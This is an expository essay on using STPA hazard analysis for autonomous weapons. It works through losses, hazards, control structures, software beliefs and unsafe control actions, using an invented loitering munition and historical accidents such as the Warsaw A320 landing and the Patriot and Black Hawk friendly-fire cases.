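# Unsafe control actions in the hazard analysis of autonomous weapons

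## How a weapon can follow its specification and still act unsafely

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its specification sets out what it must do and under which conditions, and engineers test the weapon against these requirements. A weapon can pass every test and still strike a friendly vehicle, or a building that the enemy left an hour ago. Its software acts on the latest information from the sensors, the classifier or the database, which may be out of date or may have been wrong from the start.

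In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for unsafe actions before anyone is hurt, trace their causes and write requirements to prevent them. The hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits weapons that can act unsafely while following their specification, because it treats safety as a matter of control and not only of component failure.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

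The definition above follows that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), such a weapon is distinguished by its use of information from its surroundings to trigger force. Sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and the weapon responds when the readings fit a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not pick the individual target. As a result, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026).

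A remotely piloted weapon falls outside this definition because a pilot chooses the target and gives the order to fire. This is true even if the weapon navigates automatically or its software locks on to a target the pilot has already designated. Software that only recommends targets is also excluded, because a person still has to act on the recommendation. Pilots and analysts can be wrong too, but in these cases a person makes a judgement before a false belief leads to the use of force.

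A weapon can be autonomous without sophisticated software or artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts land mines as autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions (which circle an area in search of a target) and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. A weapon can also be autonomous under human supervision, because being able to stop an attack is different from deciding to start it. Operators who can intervene in real time supervise almost all the autonomous weapons now in service, with the obvious exception of mines.

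The ICRC calls the use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict "already a reality". Militaries have mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, but are now widening both the targets and the settings. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Reuters has reported concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, although the degree of autonomy varies by system. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one. Much of the weapons' safety therefore depends, for now, on the general law of armed conflict and on how well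 each developer analyses its own weapon.

### The control loop, and a landing in Warsaw

STPA describes every system as a set of control loops. In the terms of Leveson and Thomas (2018), the standard handbook on the method, a controller is any person, organisation or piece of software that issues commands and receives information back. The commands are called control actions, and the returning information is called feedback. The controller uses feedback to form a process model, which is what it currently believes about the thing it controls and the surroundings. A control algorithm then uses the process model to determine the next control action. In software, a "belief" may be no more than a stored value such as "on the ground" or "in the air".

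A civilian accident illustrates the loop. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and a pilot and a passenger died (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, 1994).

An A320 slows after touchdown using ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift), thrust reversers (which direct the engines' thrust forwards) and wheel brakes. Reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, so the designers made the software block the spoilers and reversers until it detects certain signs of a landing. The crew could not override this check.

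| Device | Condition for use | Working, after first wheel contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least 6,300 kg of load on each main shock absorber, or wheel speed above 72 knots at both main landing gears | Fully out after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed | Full reverse power after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Sufficient wheel speed | After about 13 seconds |

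(The commission's account of the wheel brakes is inconsistent. Its description of the aircraft ties them to a reference speed that the brake computer calculates, while its account of the accident gives 72 knots.)

Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, an abrupt change of wind, so the crew flew the approach 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots. The pilot banked right against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. For the next nine seconds, the left shock absorber did not carry enough load, and the condition on wheel speed was not met either. The jolt on the right side made the crew wrongly believe that both legs were down. The pilot pressed the brakes, but they did nothing, and he asked his colleague for help. By the time the left leg was firmly down, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The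 aircraft crossed the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

In the control loop, the software was a controller, releasing the spoilers and reversers was its control action, and the shock absorber load and wheel speed were its feedback. The feedback was accurate, since the left shock absorber did lack the required load, but the software's rule wrongly treated such readings as meaning that the aircraft was in flight. The pilots, who were also controllers, believed it was on the ground. Both conclusions were partly wrong, because the A320 was running along the ground on one leg with its wings still carrying much of its weight.

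The software did what its designers specified, but how much it contributed to the accident is open to argument. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause, because they landed too fast and too far along the runway when they could still have gone around. It added that design features of the aircraft had limited their use of the brakes. It found the aircraft serviceable, though three of the four main tyres were badly worn. The nine seconds used up about 755 metres of runway, and by the commission's figures the aircraft needed roughly 310 metres more than it had. One cannot simply subtract one figure from the other, because an aircraft still partly carried by its wings brakes poorly on water. Still, the commission considered the problem important enough to recommend that the manufacturer look into a way to bypass the logic in an emergency.

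### Reliability is not safety

A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause losses, which are outcomes its stakeholders will not accept. Reliability and safety often occur together, and engineers have long treated reliability as a route to safety, but either can occur without the other.

A loitering munition whose motor will not start is unreliable, but it harms nobody while it lies in its launcher. The troubling case is a weapon that works as specified and still causes harm. Leveson and Thomas describe a naval pilot who carried out a planned test by aiming a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. Apparently, nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. They also describe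 the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false signals of contact as they unfolded. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The handbook deliberately omits references, so its stories illustrate the problem but are not evidence of how often it happens. They do show that a weapon can follow its specification and still act unsafely. Nothing on the naval aircraft had broken, and more reliable software would still have launched the live missile.

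### What a test against the specification shows

A weapon's action is conforming but unsafe if the specification requires or permits it under the controller's model of the situation, but it leads to a hazard in the actual situation. Suppose a munition is specified to search for emissions from a certain type of radar and start an engagement when it finds one. If a friendly unit switches on a captured radar of that type, the munition will follow its specification and attack the radar, endangering the unit.

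Testing can miss this because a conformance test checks only that the controller's output matches its specification. The test feeds the controller inputs that produce a particular belief about the world, then checks that it takes the action prescribed for that belief. Safety requires that, for every state of the world that can arise and every belief the controller could hold in that state, the prescribed action does not lead to a hazard.

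The true state does not appear in the first condition. Testing against a specification therefore shows that the right action follows from the belief, but not whether the belief is true. In Warsaw, *b* was "in flight" and *S(b)* was "keep the spoilers in", which is the correct output for that belief. But *w* was an aircraft with one leg on a wet runway at 170 knots. The same rule would have passed however many times it was tested. Field trials also test whether the belief matches the true state, but only in situations that someone thought to stage.

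### What the older methods look for

Two techniques dominate traditional hazard analysis. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through the components one at a time, lists the ways each can fail, and works out the effect on the whole system. In fault tree analysis (FTA), the analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and works back through AND and OR branches to the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. Where failure rates are available, the analyst combines them to estimate the probability of the unwanted event.

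This approach works well when components break. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. An engineer can interrupt that chain at any link with a coating, thicker steel or a barrier. However, the approach assumes that a component behaves the same way alone as in the whole, and that feedback loops do not matter. Its probabilities also assume that failures occur at random, whereas a flaw in a specification produces the same wrong action every time the circumstances recur.

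In an FMEA worksheet for the Warsaw landing, the entry for the landing logic might list "no output" and "wrong output", neither of which occurred. The sensor entries would cover a stuck or broken switch, and there was none. A fault tree under "spoilers do not extend" would branch into failures of the actuator, the power supply and the computer, all of which were in order.

An analyst can add a box to a fault tree for "aircraft on one leg, in a crosswind, on standing water", and a good one might. But a method built around failure does not lead the analyst to look for that case, and there is no failure rate to enter in the box. Such methods therefore tend to miss a correct command issued on a false belief, though they can catch it. This criticism comes from the inventors of STPA, a competing method, and whether STPA finds more in practice is an empirical question.

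### STAMP and the four steps of STPA

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argued that the common accident models assume accidents result from component failure, and that FTA and FMEA had changed very little while engineers built more and more software into their systems. Her alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats a system as safe as long as its controllers keep its behaviour within certain constraints. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, which can be because a part breaks, a controller has a false process model, feedback is missing, or two controllers each assume that the other is in charge. STAMP treats managers and regulators in the same way as software.

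STAMP is a set of assumptions about why accidents happen. Analysts apply it with CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) after an accident and with STPA beforehand, ideally while the design is still a sketch and changes are cheap. STPA is a worst-case method in which the analyst asks whether an action could lead to a loss under bad external conditions, and does not need to estimate how likely those conditions are. The example of a landing aircraft can illustrate its four steps.

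The analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses to prevent, which in this aircraft example are the deaths of people on board. They then list the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One hazard is too little deceleration after landing. The analysts invert it to get a safety constraint, which requires the aircraft to slow at a stated rate within a stated time of touchdown.

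Next they model the control structure by drawing a diagram of all the controllers in order of authority, with commands running down and feedback running up. The A320's diagram would place the landing logic between the crew and the spoilers, with no way for the crew to bypass it. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe action.

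The third step is to identify the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts ask in what contexts it would be hazardous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or apply it for the wrong duration. An example of an unsafe control action is "The software withholds the spoilers during the landing roll". Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the actual state, *w*, and not what the controller believes, *b*. The analysts can then look for mismatches between the two.

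Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect. In the handbook's example, an automatic brake controller does not brake after touchdown because its process model still shows the aircraft in the air. Possible reasons include wheels sliding on a wet runway and conflicting signals during a crosswind landing. The example closely resembles the Warsaw accident and shows where such a case fits in the method, but the handbook appeared 25 years after the accident, so the example is not evidence that an analyst in the 1980s would have foreseen it. The analysts then use each scenario to derive a requirement, a design change or a test. In some tests, engineers deliberately make the controller's process model incorrect.

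## Defining the losses, the hazards and the control structure

STPA starts from the outcomes that people want to prevent. For an airliner or a chemical plant, the list is easy to begin because nobody wants either of them to kill anyone. A weapon exists to destroy things and often to kill people, so its analysts have to separate the destruction its users want from the destruction they must prevent before they can call any of its actions safe or unsafe.

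### An invented munition and its real relatives

Suppose that an army is developing a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and dives on its target. A commander authorises it to attack vehicle-mounted military radars in a set area for two hours. To "commit" is to start an engagement of a particular target, and to "abort" is to stop the engagement before the munition applies force. The analysts work with these figures:

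| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Interval between observations of the surroundings | 10 seconds |
| Time from commit to impact | 20 seconds |
| Last moment at which an abort works | 5 seconds before impact |
| Minimum distance between protected persons and the point of impact | 100 metres |

Protected persons are people the law of war forbids attacking. Most are civilians who take no direct part in the fighting, but the term also covers the wounded, medical staff and soldiers who have surrendered.

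An abort can succeed only in the first 15 seconds after commit, so anything the software or a human learns later comes too late. The software receives one or two new observations in those 15 seconds, depending on how long before commit the last one came.

Real weapons have worked in much the same way. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two. The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, flew to where its crew expected an enemy ship. If it found none, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) came after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi crews hid their missile launchers and moved them after firing. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that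 matched its library of approved targets.

LOCAAS did well in tests, but the US military never fielded it. According to CNAS, defence leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially for longer or wider searches. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and introduced new vulnerabilities. The invented munition has such a link, and its analysts have to assume it will sometimes fail.

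### Losses, and what the law of war adds

To define losses, Leveson and Thomas have analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each values, and turn each answer into a loss. For a weapon, this procedure has a gap, because the people most at risk, such as villagers under the flight path, cannot take part as the army, the funding ministry and the manufacturer can.

Two rules of the law of war, both in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), fill part of the gap. The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and to cancel the attack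 if the target turns out to be protected.

Under the principle of distinction, analysts should list harm to civilians as a loss whether or not any stakeholder asks for it. The principle also helps define "lawful target". An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck-mounted radar that guides missiles meets this test, but the same model may not once a civil airport uses it to guide airliners, even though its signal is unchanged. Precaution matters more for the control structure, because some controller must be responsible for verifying the target and must receive the information needed to do so.

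The analysts count an attack on a friendly or civilian vehicle as a hazard even if it was an honest mistake, because the people in the vehicle are in just as much danger. The law treats such mistakes differently. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a commander who attacks the vehicle after careful checks may have broken no rule.

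For the munition, the list of losses can be short:

| | Loss |
|---|---|
| L-1 | Death or injury of civilians or other protected persons |
| L-2 | Death or injury of friendly forces |
| L-3 | Destruction of civilian or friendly property |
| L-4 | Loss of the mission |

No entry mentions a component or a cause such as human error, in line with the handbook's advice. The list also omits the radar's crew, who are enemy combatants the army intends to attack. The analysts take that decision as given. Someone may well object to it, but STPA is the wrong place to settle the objection. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording any loss that the analysts deliberately exclude, and for a weapon this exclusion should be recorded first.

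The stakeholders can also rank the losses. Every later finding traces back to at least one loss, so the engineers can use the ranking to decide which findings to deal with first. Ranking the losses also forces the army to state how much of the mission it would give up to protect a civilian, a decision it might otherwise leave to whoever sets a threshold in the software.

### Why "the weapon kills someone" is not a hazard

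"The weapon kills someone" fails as a hazard because it describes an outcome, not a state of the system, and because killing may be what the user wants. The matching safety constraint would be that the weapon never kills anyone, and the only sure way to satisfy it is to have no weapon. The handbook makes the same point about "aircraft in flight", a state that could lead to a loss but that nobody can prevent without giving up aircraft.

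Radiation therapy poses a similar problem, because the machine treats patients by damaging tissue. In the handbook's example list, the hazard is a dose that is wrong in amount, location or timing, including a dose given to the wrong patient. The list includes both undertreatment and overexposure as losses, so a machine that never switches on does not count as safe. A weapon's hazard list similarly needs to cover force used on the wrong object, force used at the wrong place or time, and force withheld when someone's life depends on it.

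Leveson and Thomas build each hazard from three parts: the system, the condition to prevent and the losses that condition can lead to. For the munition, the system includes the aircraft, its software, the operator, the commander and the data they load. The handbook draws the system boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. The operators of a nuclear plant can control whether radioactive material escapes into the wind, but not the wind itself. Likewise, the munition's designers can influence whether it strikes while someone is on a road, but not who walks there.

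| | Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The weapon system applies force to an object that is not a lawful, authorised target | L-1, L-2, L-3 |
| H-2 | The weapon system applies force while a protected person is within 100 metres of the point of impact | L-1 |
| H-3 | The weapon system leaves a live warhead behind when the authorised period ends | L-1, L-2, L-3 |
| H-4 | The weapon system comes closer to friendly aircraft than the minimum separation | L-2, L-3, L-4 |
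| H-5 | The weapon system leaves an incoming attack unopposed while it could still stop it (defensive weapons) | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 |

A hazard does not always lead to a loss. If the munition dives on an empty barn, H-1 has still occurred, because in the worst case a family would be inside. "Lawful" and "authorised" are separate conditions. An enemy radar just outside the set area may be a lawful target, but the commander has not authorised an attack on it, perhaps because allied troops are moving in. H-2 applies even when the target is both lawful and authorised. The commander sets its 100-metre limit, which may be stricter than the law. The law allows some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

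H-5 is easy to forget. If a ship's defensive gun holds its fire as a missile comes in, the crew may die even though the gun has struck nothing it should not have. The handbook's list for military aviation includes weapons that do not deploy on command, but links this only to loss of the mission. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006), which covers missile defence, likewise treats a missing command to enable firing as a concern for the mission, because the hazard under study is inadvertent launch. For the loitering munition, the counterpart of H-5 is leaving a radar working when it could have attacked it. That is chiefly a loss of the mission, unless friendly pilots are about to fly within range of the missiles that the radar guides.

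Bad wording at this stage can hide a problem for the rest of the analysis. Here are some drafts that the handbook's rules would reject:

| Draft hazard | Fault |
|---|---|
| "The camera misses a pedestrian" | Names a component and a cause, and so draws attention away from other causes |
| "The munition engages unsafely" | Does not say what would make the engagement unsafe |
| "Accidental launch" | Leaves out a deliberate launch at the wrong object |
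| "Civilians enter the area" | Describes the surroundings, which the designers do not control |
| "The munition flies with a live warhead" | Describes a state the munition needs for its job |

The handbook advises against "unintended" and "accidental" as well as "unsafe", and suggests no more than about seven to ten hazards. Its military aviation list does not quite follow this advice. Like "accidental launch", "uncommanded launch" leaves out strikes that the software orders because its model of the situation is wrong, and "collateral damage or friendly fire" reads more like two losses than a hazard. Together, the entries do cover both uncommanded launches and these mistaken strikes, so an analyst could start from the full list.

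A well-defined hazard also covers cases where the controller gives the right command but the system does not carry it out properly, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies as one way a system can reach a hazardous state. If the software orders an abort and the munition's control surfaces jam, a protected person near the target is still in danger, and H-2 applies as written.

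### Hazards based on facts and hazards based on beliefs

Analysts can follow all these rules and still define a hazard by the weapon's own classification of an object. Suppose they define the hazard as "The munition engages an object that it has not classified as a target." As long as the munition works as specified, this hazard cannot occur, whatever the munition hits, because the specification lets the software commit only to objects that it has classified as targets. The definition sounds strict and is easy to test, but analysts who used it would find no unsafe commit and could declare the weapon safe.

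The table compares this belief-based hazard with H-1, which depends on what the object really is. All the strikes take place inside the authorised area and period.

| The munition strikes | Belief-based hazard | H-1 |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy radar that it classified as a target | No | No |
| A friendly radar that it classified as a target | No | Yes |
| An enemy radar that it did not classify as a target | Yes | No |
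| A farm truck that it did not classify as a target | Yes | Yes |

The friendly radar is the conforming but unsafe case, and the belief-based wording does not cover it. The wording does cover the strike on an enemy radar that the software had not classified as a target. Engineers should repair that fault, because the next object struck might be a farm truck, but the fault is a cause of hazards and belongs in the fourth step of STPA.

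Published analyses of friendly fire contain similar wording. On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, lists three hazards:

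- A friendly aircraft was within range of the missile system.
- The system did not correctly identify the aircraft as friendly.
- The system engaged the aircraft.

McCarthy concedes that nobody can remove the presence of friendly aircraft without giving up the mission, so under the handbook's rules it is part of the environment and not a hazard. The missing identification is a false or absent belief. An unidentified aircraft comes to no harm if nobody fires at it, and McCarthy remarks that the misclassification was not strictly necessary for an engagement. The remaining condition, the engagement of a friendly aircraft, is a fact about the world and would have sufficed by itself. McCarthy was explaining an accident that had already happened, and the conditions that led up to it belong in such an account. Listing them as hazards would do more damage in an analysis of a new design, where the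 list of hazards determines what the analysts look for.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, studies a 1994 accident in which two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The paper defines the hazard as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and shooting at it. Because "mistaking" builds one cause into the hazard, the definition would exclude a missile that was launched by an electrical fault and hit a correctly identified helicopter. The paper's safety constraint covers that case because it forbids firing weapons at friendly aircraft, whatever the cause.

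Software cannot obey a rule about facts it cannot observe, so a requirement for the software has to refer to data. One such requirement might be "commit only if the latest camera image shows nobody within 100 metres". Analysts use the hazard to check whether that requirement is good enough, for example when someone is under a tree or arrives after the image is taken. They cannot do this if the hazard also refers only to the image. The same applies to a classifier trained on examples. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) observes that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

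### The munition's control structure

The munition has three controllers, and the analysts draw them in the second step of STPA.

```
                     COMMANDER
  authorise area, period   |  ^   search and strike
  and target type;         |  |   reports; requests
  withdraw authorisation   v  |   for new orders

                     OPERATOR
  load mission data;       |  ^   position, mode, fuel,
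  launch; abort; recall    |  |   chosen target, camera
                           v  |   images

                 ON-BOARD SOFTWARE
  steer; commit; abort;    |  ^   radar signals, camera
  arm; disarm              |  |   images, position,
                           v  |   state of warhead

           AIRCRAFT, SENSORS AND WARHEAD
```

The software also relies on two inputs from parties that do not command the munition in flight. The developer supplies the target library, which holds the features of each listed radar, and headquarters provides a list of friendly positions.

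The operator has no "approve target" command, because a munition that required one would not be autonomous. Both the operator and the software can still order an abort. McCarthy drew a similar constraint from the Tornado accident, requiring a way to end an engagement after a launch against a friendly aircraft.

An arrow in the diagram means only that the design provides a way to send a command or information. Leveson and Thomas stress that the message may never be sent or arrive, and that the receiver may not obey it. The diagram at first leaves out hardware such as antennas and satellites, so analysts can draw it before anyone has designed that hardware. They can start with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process. *Systems-theoretic process analysis and safety-guided design of military systems* (Horney, 2017) applies STPA to a future military aircraft from the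 concept stage, when the designers are still comparing alternatives.

For an existing weapon, the analysts should draw the control structure as it is in the field. McCarthy's diagram of the Patriot battery marks its link to battalion headquarters as not operational, whereas a diagram taken from the manual would have shown it working. The communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a voice relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the full picture of the airspace.

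The control structure could continue upwards. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, includes managers, regulators and manufacturers as controllers, and the equipment and its operators are only a small part of her diagram. She also expects manufacturers to tell their customers what they assumed about the conditions of use. For instance, the munition's developer might have assumed that friendly units never operate captured radars. If nobody tells the commander about this assumption, he cannot know that it matters when his own troops start using one.

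### What the software believes, and from when

The analysts next work out what information each controller needs. The handbook does this in a table with three columns: the controller's responsibility, the belief it needs and the feedback that supports the belief. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to release the brakes briefly in a skid, so it needs to detect skidding, which it can do from wheel speed. The munition's software must not attack when protected persons are near the target, so it needs a belief about who is within 100 metres, which it bases on camera images.

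Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, argue that a control diagram is not enough when several machines work together, because it does not show what state each machine is in or whether the machines have consistent information about those states. They applied STPA to a quarry where driverless vehicles carry gravel. A central system controls the fleet, but an operator can ask to take over one vehicle by remote control. If the central system releases the vehicle when nobody has asked for it, the vehicle may move with no controller connected. They add a separate model of the states to check for inconsistencies.

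Leveson, by contrast, holds that such "systems of systems" need no new concepts, because an analyst can always redraw the boundary around the whole. STPA can represent disagreements, since every controller has a process model that may be false. But Baumgart and Punnekkat are right about the diagram, which shows only where information can flow. An analyst who works from the diagram alone could easily miss that the operator's screen shows "searching" when the munition has already committed.

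A table of beliefs is a simple remedy. For a weapon it needs a time stamp for each belief and a note of what the software assumes when no update comes. Here is such a table for the first draft of the munition's design:

| Belief of the software | Source | Time stamp | Assumption when no update comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal comes from a listed type of military radar | Radar receiver and target library | Last observation; issue date of the library | The last classification stands |
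| The radar is on a vehicle at a certain position | Camera and radar receiver | Last observation | The vehicle has not moved |
| The radar belongs to the enemy | List of friendly positions, loaded before launch | Time at which headquarters compiled the list | Any radar not on the list is the enemy's |
| No protected person is within 100 metres of the point of impact | Camera | Last observation | Nobody has arrived |
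| The munition is inside the authorised area | Satellite navigation | Last position fix | The munition has kept its speed and heading |
| The two hours are not over | On-board clock | Moment of activation | The clock is right |
| The authorisation still stands | Operator, over the data link | Last message | Nobody has withdrawn it |
| The warhead is armed, or disarmed | Sensor in the warhead | Last reading | The last reading stands |

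The time stamp should record when the fact was observed, not when the software received it. Suppose headquarters compiles the list of friendly positions at 6:00, the operator launches the munition at 7:30, and the software commits at 9:15. By then the list has been on board for an hour and three quarters, but the positions in it are more than three hours old.

Ownership of the radar is the weakest entry in the table, because no sensor on the munition measures it and the draft design has no way to update the list in flight. If a friendly unit captures a radar at 8:00, the software will treat that unit as an enemy until the munition lands or strikes. The authorisation entry has a different weakness. The software receives nothing when the commander has not changed his mind, and it also receives nothing when the enemy jams the data link, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

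Designers of real systems have had to choose such assumptions too. Before the Black Hawk accident, the helicopters flew into mountainous terrain and disappeared from the radar of the AWACS, the aircraft tracking flights in the area. Leveson and colleagues report that the AWACS computer kept moving their tracks across the display at the last known speed and direction, but without the letter that marked them as helicopters. In the Patriot, the lack of a reply to the electronic friend-or-foe signal was one criterion for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado met this criterion because it did not reply, probably due to a power fault that its crew did not know about.

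The munition's designers could replace most of these assumptions with "unknown" and forbid the software to commit while any entry is unknown. That would suit a munition that hunts radars, since the usual result is a missed target. On a ship, the same rule could prevent a defensive gun from firing at an incoming missile and so cause H-5.

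## Identifying the unsafe control actions

After drawing the control structure, the analysts take its commands one at a time and work out when each would be dangerous. No command is dangerous in every situation, because the engineers would have left such a command out of the design. An abort saves lives when a child walks up to the target, but it may get friendly pilots killed when the target is a radar guiding missiles at them. Leveson and Thomas therefore define an unsafe control action (UCA) as a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. The definition also covers a command that the controller should have given but did not.

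In the munition's draft design, nobody could correct the list of friendly positions during flight. Suppose the designers give the operator two more commands, each requiring the commander's approval. "Extend mission" lengthens the authorised period. "Update target list" replaces the list of radar types that the munition may attack and friendly positions that it must spare. The second command solves the original problem, but both can be unsafe, so the analysts add them to the control structure and examine them with the other control actions.

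### Four ways a command can be unsafe

For every command, the analysts consider four types of unsafe control action:

1. The controller does not give the command, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

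A command can be unsafe because of what it contains. If the commander approves 30 more minutes and the operator extends the mission by 60, the operator was right to extend it but extended it by too much. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to check every command that carries a quantity for values that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

The order of control actions matters because, as CNAS points out, an engagement is a sequence of actions that ends in an attack. Arming the warhead is a normal part of that sequence, but it is unsafe while the munition is still next to its launch crew.

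Duration applies only to commands that last. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) gives the example of a reconnaissance aircraft that turns for too long and stalls. The munition's steering has a duration, but a commit does not. Designers can replace a lasting command with two brief ones, such as "start braking" and "stop braking". Stopping too soon then becomes a "stop braking" command given too early, so the analysts still find the problem as long as they examine both commands.

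Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, though their handbook does not print the proof. The claim is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong only in its context, content, timing or duration. But Thomas (2013) reports in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that "applied too long" was added to the list only in 2011, after a more systematic procedure found cases that earlier analyses had missed. Even a complete list of types does not give analysts a complete list of contexts, and finding those contexts is most of the work.

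### How to write one down

A well-written unsafe control action has five parts:

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Link to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The on-board software | gives | the commit command | when a protected person is within 100 metres of the point of impact | [H-2] |

Engineers use the context to work out what to prevent, so it has to be specific. Thomas gives the example of a space station whose robotic arm "captures space vehicle too early", which is too vague for an engineer to do much with. If the analysts write instead that the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on, the engineer can design something to stop it. Analysts also sometimes write the result where the context should be, as in "The software commits, killing a civilian", so the reader can't tell when the software should not have committed. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts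 STPA to machine learning, gives the context its own column in the table, where an empty cell is hard to overlook.

The link at the end should lead to a hazard, not directly to a loss. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, links to losses and acknowledges that this departs from the standard method. For the munition, linking to losses would hide the difference between hazards that need different fixes. It could kill a civilian (L-1) by striking a farm truck or by striking a real radar with a farmer beside it. Preventing the first requires better target identification (H-1), and preventing the second requires a better check of the surroundings (H-2).

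Sometimes the analysts find an action that is plainly unsafe and fits no hazard on their list. Suppose the munition is circling an enemy radar and does not commit, and friendly pilots fly into range of the missiles that the radar guides. H-5 comes closest, but the analysts wrote it for defensive weapons. Leveson and Thomas treat such a gap as a sign that a hazard may be missing, so the analysts go back and add one:

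| | Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| H-6 | The weapon system leaves a radar that the commander has authorised it to attack working while friendly aircraft are within range of the missiles the radar guides | L-2, L-4 |

An existing safeguard is no reason to leave an unsafe control action off the list. Leveson and Thomas would list a commit with a civilian nearby even though the operator can see the camera images and abort. The operator may be looking elsewhere, or the enemy may be jamming the data link. Even if the operator always aborted it, nobody would want the software to commit in that situation.

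### The munition's table

The table below covers four of the munition's commands. The software gives the commit and abort commands, and the operator gives the other two. The operator's own abort would need a separate row, because the operator works from different information.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
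| Commit | UCA-1: The software does not commit to an authorised enemy radar while friendly aircraft are within range of its missiles [H-6] | UCA-2: The software commits when the object is not an enemy military radar [H-1]<br>UCA-3: The software commits when the target is outside the authorised area or the commander has withdrawn the authorisation [H-1]<br>UCA-4: The software commits when a protected person is within 100 metres of the point of impact [H-2] | UCA-5: The software commits too late, less than 20 seconds before the authorised period ends [H-1] | Not applicable |
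| Abort | UCA-6: The software does not abort when a protected person comes within 100 metres of the point of impact after commit [H-2] | UCA-7: The software aborts when the warhead is armed and too little fuel remains to fly home [H-3] | UCA-8: The software aborts too late, more than 15 seconds after commit, when a protected person is within 100 metres of the point of impact [H-2] | Not applicable |
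| Extend mission | UCA-9: The operator does not extend the mission when the commander has approved more time to protect friendly aircraft within range of the radar's missiles [H-6] | UCA-10: The operator extends the mission by more time than the commander has approved [H-1]<br>UCA-11: The operator extends the mission when too little fuel remains for the extra time [H-3] | UCA-12: The operator extends the mission before replacing a target list that no longer matches friendly positions [H-1] | Not applicable |
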